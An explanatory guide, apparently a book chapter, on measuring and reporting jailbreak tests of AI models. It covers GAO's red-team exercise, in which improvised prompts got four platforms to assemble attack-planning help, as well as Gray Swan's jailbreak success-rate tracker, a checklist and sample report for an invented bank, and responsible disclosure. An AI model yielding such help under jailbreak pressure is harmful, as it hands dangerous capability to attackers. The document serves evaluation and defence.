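*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how GAO checked the plans. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, photographed suggested materials and visited suggested locations. They built nothing and could not verify every step. These checks are still strong evidence that the violations were possible, and much better evidence than an automated judge's verdict.

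The tests also show why a fixed set of attacks can give false reassurance. The investigators began with prompts from academic studies, NIST and the research organisation MITRE, but these failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after improvising in response to the answers.

GAO succeeded in all four of its tests, but even if the four were a random sample from a larger group, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 51% to 100%. GAO also kept trying until it had potentially feasible information or had spent 24 working hours, so its result describes a persistent attacker rather than a single attempt.

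Readers also can't use the results to rank the platforms, because each one faced only one scenario and GAO identified them only by letter. Readers know the goals, the time limit and who judged the answers, but can't match a result to a product.

OpenAI replied that three (0.9%) of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its current policy. This doesn't contradict GAO's assessment, which judged what the investigators had obtained by the end of the conversation, because a few bad answers can be enough to complete a plan.

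GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure how much time an attacker would save, a test would also need people to attempt the same task without AI.

### What Gray Swan's tracker shows

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker gives rates and lets readers compare models. For 54 models, Gray Swan publishes the chance that one attempt at a jailbreak will obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. These are three of the results from November 2026:

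| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker's front page gives the attempt budget, names the models, and explains that the attacks include single messages and longer conversations. It doesn't give the number of goals, the judge, the models' settings or any uncertainty intervals. Gray Swan's separate methodology page is worth checking before relying on a small difference. If Gray Swan had run 1,000 independent tests on each model, chance could easily explain the gap between 1.4% and 2.3%, but not the gap between 1.4% and 5.7%.

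Gray Swan collects its attacks through public competitions, so a low rate on the tracker is better evidence about known attacks than about future ones.

The competition results also depend heavily on the unit of counting. In one set, covering 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks. The success rate was 2.8% per message, but 1,179 people, or 26%, achieved at least one break. Neither figure is an attack success rate (ASR), which is calculated per goal.

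Comparisons can also use other measures, such as the cost of an attack, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses. The result depends on the test, whatever the measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

### The contents, with reasons

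The bank's full report should include:

1. The exact versions and settings: checkpoint, system prompt, temperature, filters, thresholds and test dates. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later result concerns the same system. Dates matter most for hosted models, because SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.
2. The policy text, with its version number and the written definition of each violation. Readers may otherwise have a different idea of what counts as investment advice.
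3. The goal set, including who wrote it and how they chose the goals. Easy goals produce high success rates.
4. The threat model. A rate for casual customers is poor evidence about fraudsters.
5. The attempt budget, and whether it counts blocked messages. More attempts usually mean more successes.
6. Results for all four combinations of model and guardrails, so that readers can see whether the model or the filters need work.
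7. The judge and its error rates in each configuration. At low success rates, most of the reported violations may be false.
8. An interval for every rate, and the method used to calculate it. Otherwise a small test looks as conclusive as a large one.
9. False blocks, measured on ordinary messages and on permitted look-alikes. An assistant that refused everything would have a perfect ASR.
10. The worst confirmed cases, described by severity. An average can hide one disastrous leak.
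11. What the testers did not test. Readers tend to assume that anything missing was satisfactory.
12. Who did the testing, what they had access to, and who could change their report.

The test report should include results with the guardrails off, because a test of the production system alone can miss weaknesses that the guardrails hide. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked several configurations built on one checkpoint for help in evading the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders. The system with full production safeguards refused every request, but an early version with OpenAI's separate biology filters off refused only 2.1%, although earlier pre-release models had refused every request.

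The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The invented bank could add the last two to its own low, medium and high grades.

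A short statement about independence can help readers decide how much weight to give the findings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text but redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

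Financial ties matter too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no equity in the company they assess. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps: its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models. A report can disclose all of these even if no standard requires it. The bank's own testers can't be independent in this sense, but they can say whom they report to and whether their pay depends on the launch.

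### A one-page report for the bank

This sample uses the invented bank's figures. The summary comes first because some readers will read nothing else.

> **Customer assistant: results of jailbreak testing (invented example).** **We recommend postponing the public launch.** The bank's launch rule requires strong evidence that the true success rate of jailbreaks is below 5%, and this test does not provide it. Testers made one attempt at each of 200 forbidden results, and an automated judge counted 14 successes (7%), some of which may be false alarms. Two people should read those 14 answers, which will take less than half an hour. If they confirm four or more violations, the assistant has failed, and the model team should retrain it and improve the filters for the rules it broke. If they confirm three or fewer, somebody must read the other answers before the managers decide.

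| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| System | The checkpoint, system prompt and two filters proposed for launch (versions, settings and dates in Annex A) |
| Policy | The bank's current rules, with a definition of each violation (Annex B) |
| Goals | 100 general harms and 100 breaches of the bank's own rules (Annex C) |
| Attacker and budget | A casual customer with no knowledge of jailbreaks, who makes one attempt per goal |
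| Guardrails off | Original model: 12 violations, 6% (interval 3.5% to 10.2%). Fine-tuned model: 46, 23% (17.7% to 29.3%) |
| Guardrails on | Original model: 5 violations, 2.5% (1.1% to 5.7%). Fine-tuned model: 14, 7% (4.2% to 11.4%) |
| Judge | Finds 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. Error rates with guardrails on still need checking |
| Rate after correcting for judge errors | 2.4% or 5.3% with guardrails on, depending on how the judge handles block messages. The intervals reach at least 7.5% and 10.5% |
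| False blocks | The filters stop about 1% of permitted messages, or about 1,000 in 100,000 |
| Worst cases | None confirmed yet. Staff will grade the 14 answers by severity after reading them |
| Not tested | Repeated attempts, published jailbreaks, long conversations, and languages other than English |
| Testers | The bank's own staff. No outsider has checked the results |

Once staff have read the answers, the report might include this entry under "worst cases": "High severity: The model recommended a named fund to a customer about to retire, based on the customer's savings. This took one attempt and no special knowledge." Managers can judge how serious this is without seeing the request that caused it.

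### A misleading summary of the same data

Somebody who wanted to launch the assistant could write this instead:

> The guardrails cut successful attacks by 89%. Only 2.4% now succeed, well below the bank's 5% limit and less than half the original model's 6%. The assistant is ready to launch.

Every figure comes from the bank's results, but the conclusion is wrong. The 89% and 2.4% figures both depend on the assumption that the judge makes the same errors with guardrails on and off. Under the bank's other assumptions, the reduction is 75% or 61%. The 5% limit applies to the upper end of the interval, which is at least 7.5% even under the first, more favourable assumption.

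The comparison with the original model is worse because it sets the finished assistant's corrected rate of 2.4% against the original model's uncorrected 6%, and only the assistant has guardrails. With the same correction, the original model's rate falls to 1.2%, so the assistant no longer looks safer. The summary also leaves out the attempt budget, so a manager might think that the 2.4% covers customers who keep trying.

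### What to withhold

Testers should report a working attack first to whoever can fix the weakness. For the invented bank, that means its model team, the supplier of its filters and, if the attack also works on the original model, that model's developer. Managers need to know how serious the attack is and which system it affects, but not how to repeat it.

SecureBio followed this order with GPT-6.2 Astra. It received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the DNA screening test even with the biology filters off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. On 2 December, SecureBio published its summary, which included the refusal rates before and after the fix.

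This order works less well for open-weight models. The developer can't repair copies that other organisations have already downloaded, so publishing a working attack could expose those organisations for as long as they use the copies. In that case, the bank should publish only the type of attack.

GAO had to show the public what the platforms had produced without distributing plans for an attack, so it published a table of the kinds of help each platform gave and re-created some of the output with redactions. It did not publish its techniques. According to Brinsa, two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Testers should therefore save each response as soon as they receive it.

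A test is harder to check when its items are secret. Chouldechova and colleagues found the harmless prompts in an earlier study's "harmful" test set only because they could read the set. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents that kind of review.

The bank can disclose most of its method without publishing the attacks. It could release the definitions of violations, the judge's instructions, the number of goals and attempts of each type, and a numbered list of results. An outside reviewer could see the complete records in confidence, choose some attempts at random, and rerun and rescore them. The bank could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld records, which is a short code calculated from them. If anyone later altered the records, their hash would no longer match the published one.

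The AI Security Institute provides a template of questions for evaluating safeguards, and accepts that some parties may receive fewer details than others. Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding safety information, which are that it could help malicious people or could be commercially sensitive. Companies could easily use the second reason to withhold embarrassing results. A redacted report should therefore state what kind of material is missing, who removed it, and whether it would change the conclusions.

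### An open pipeline for evidence under EU rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (risk of large-scale harm to society) to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but it doesn't specify which tests give useful evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that gathers some of that evidence. The system sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for such models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

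The system first gives each model the original items but leaves these results out of the final score because the models' training data may include public benchmarks. It then alters each item in four ways, such as changing the wording or framing, and also places it in a simulated work setting with documents and a conversation history. If a benchmark has no fixed scoring rule, two language models judge the answers.

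Users can view either an average score or a worst-case score. If $s_{ij}$ is the safety score for version $j$ of item $i$, with $N$ items and $m$ versions of each, then

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j s_{ij}$$

Suppose a model scores 100 on four versions of every item and 0 on the fifth. Its average is 80, but its worst-case score is 0. Another model that scores 0 on all versions of one item in five, and 100 on the rest, gets 80 on both measures. The difference between the average and worst-case scores shows how much an attacker could gain by trying other versions of a request. Across 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average.

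Some of that drop may come from faulty alterations. A human rater compared a sample of the altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. One faulty version could set the worst-case score for its item. The judges seem more reliable, since they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other ($\kappa$ of 0.78 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

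The dashboard can also take account of a model's general capability, because a more capable model could do more damage if it misbehaved. It combines the safety score $s$ with a capability score $c$:

$$\text{score}(w)=s^{1-w}(100-c)^w$$

Here $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 70, and another has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 30. With $w=0$, the first leads by 80 to 60. With $w=0.5$, the second leads by about 65 to 49, although neither model's behaviour has changed. A published ranking of this kind needs to include the weight used.

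Emmerson and colleagues publish their code, data and results, and let users trace each score to its benchmarks. They caution that the scores do not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance. The invented bank could not use the scores to approve its assistant, because they do not cover its fine-tuned checkpoint or its own rules. It could adopt their practice of showing average and worst-case results together.

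The researchers also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and nobody checked whether the volunteers' self-ratings were accurate. Still, the result is a good reason for the bank to keep the "not tested" line on the first page of its report instead of moving it to an annex.
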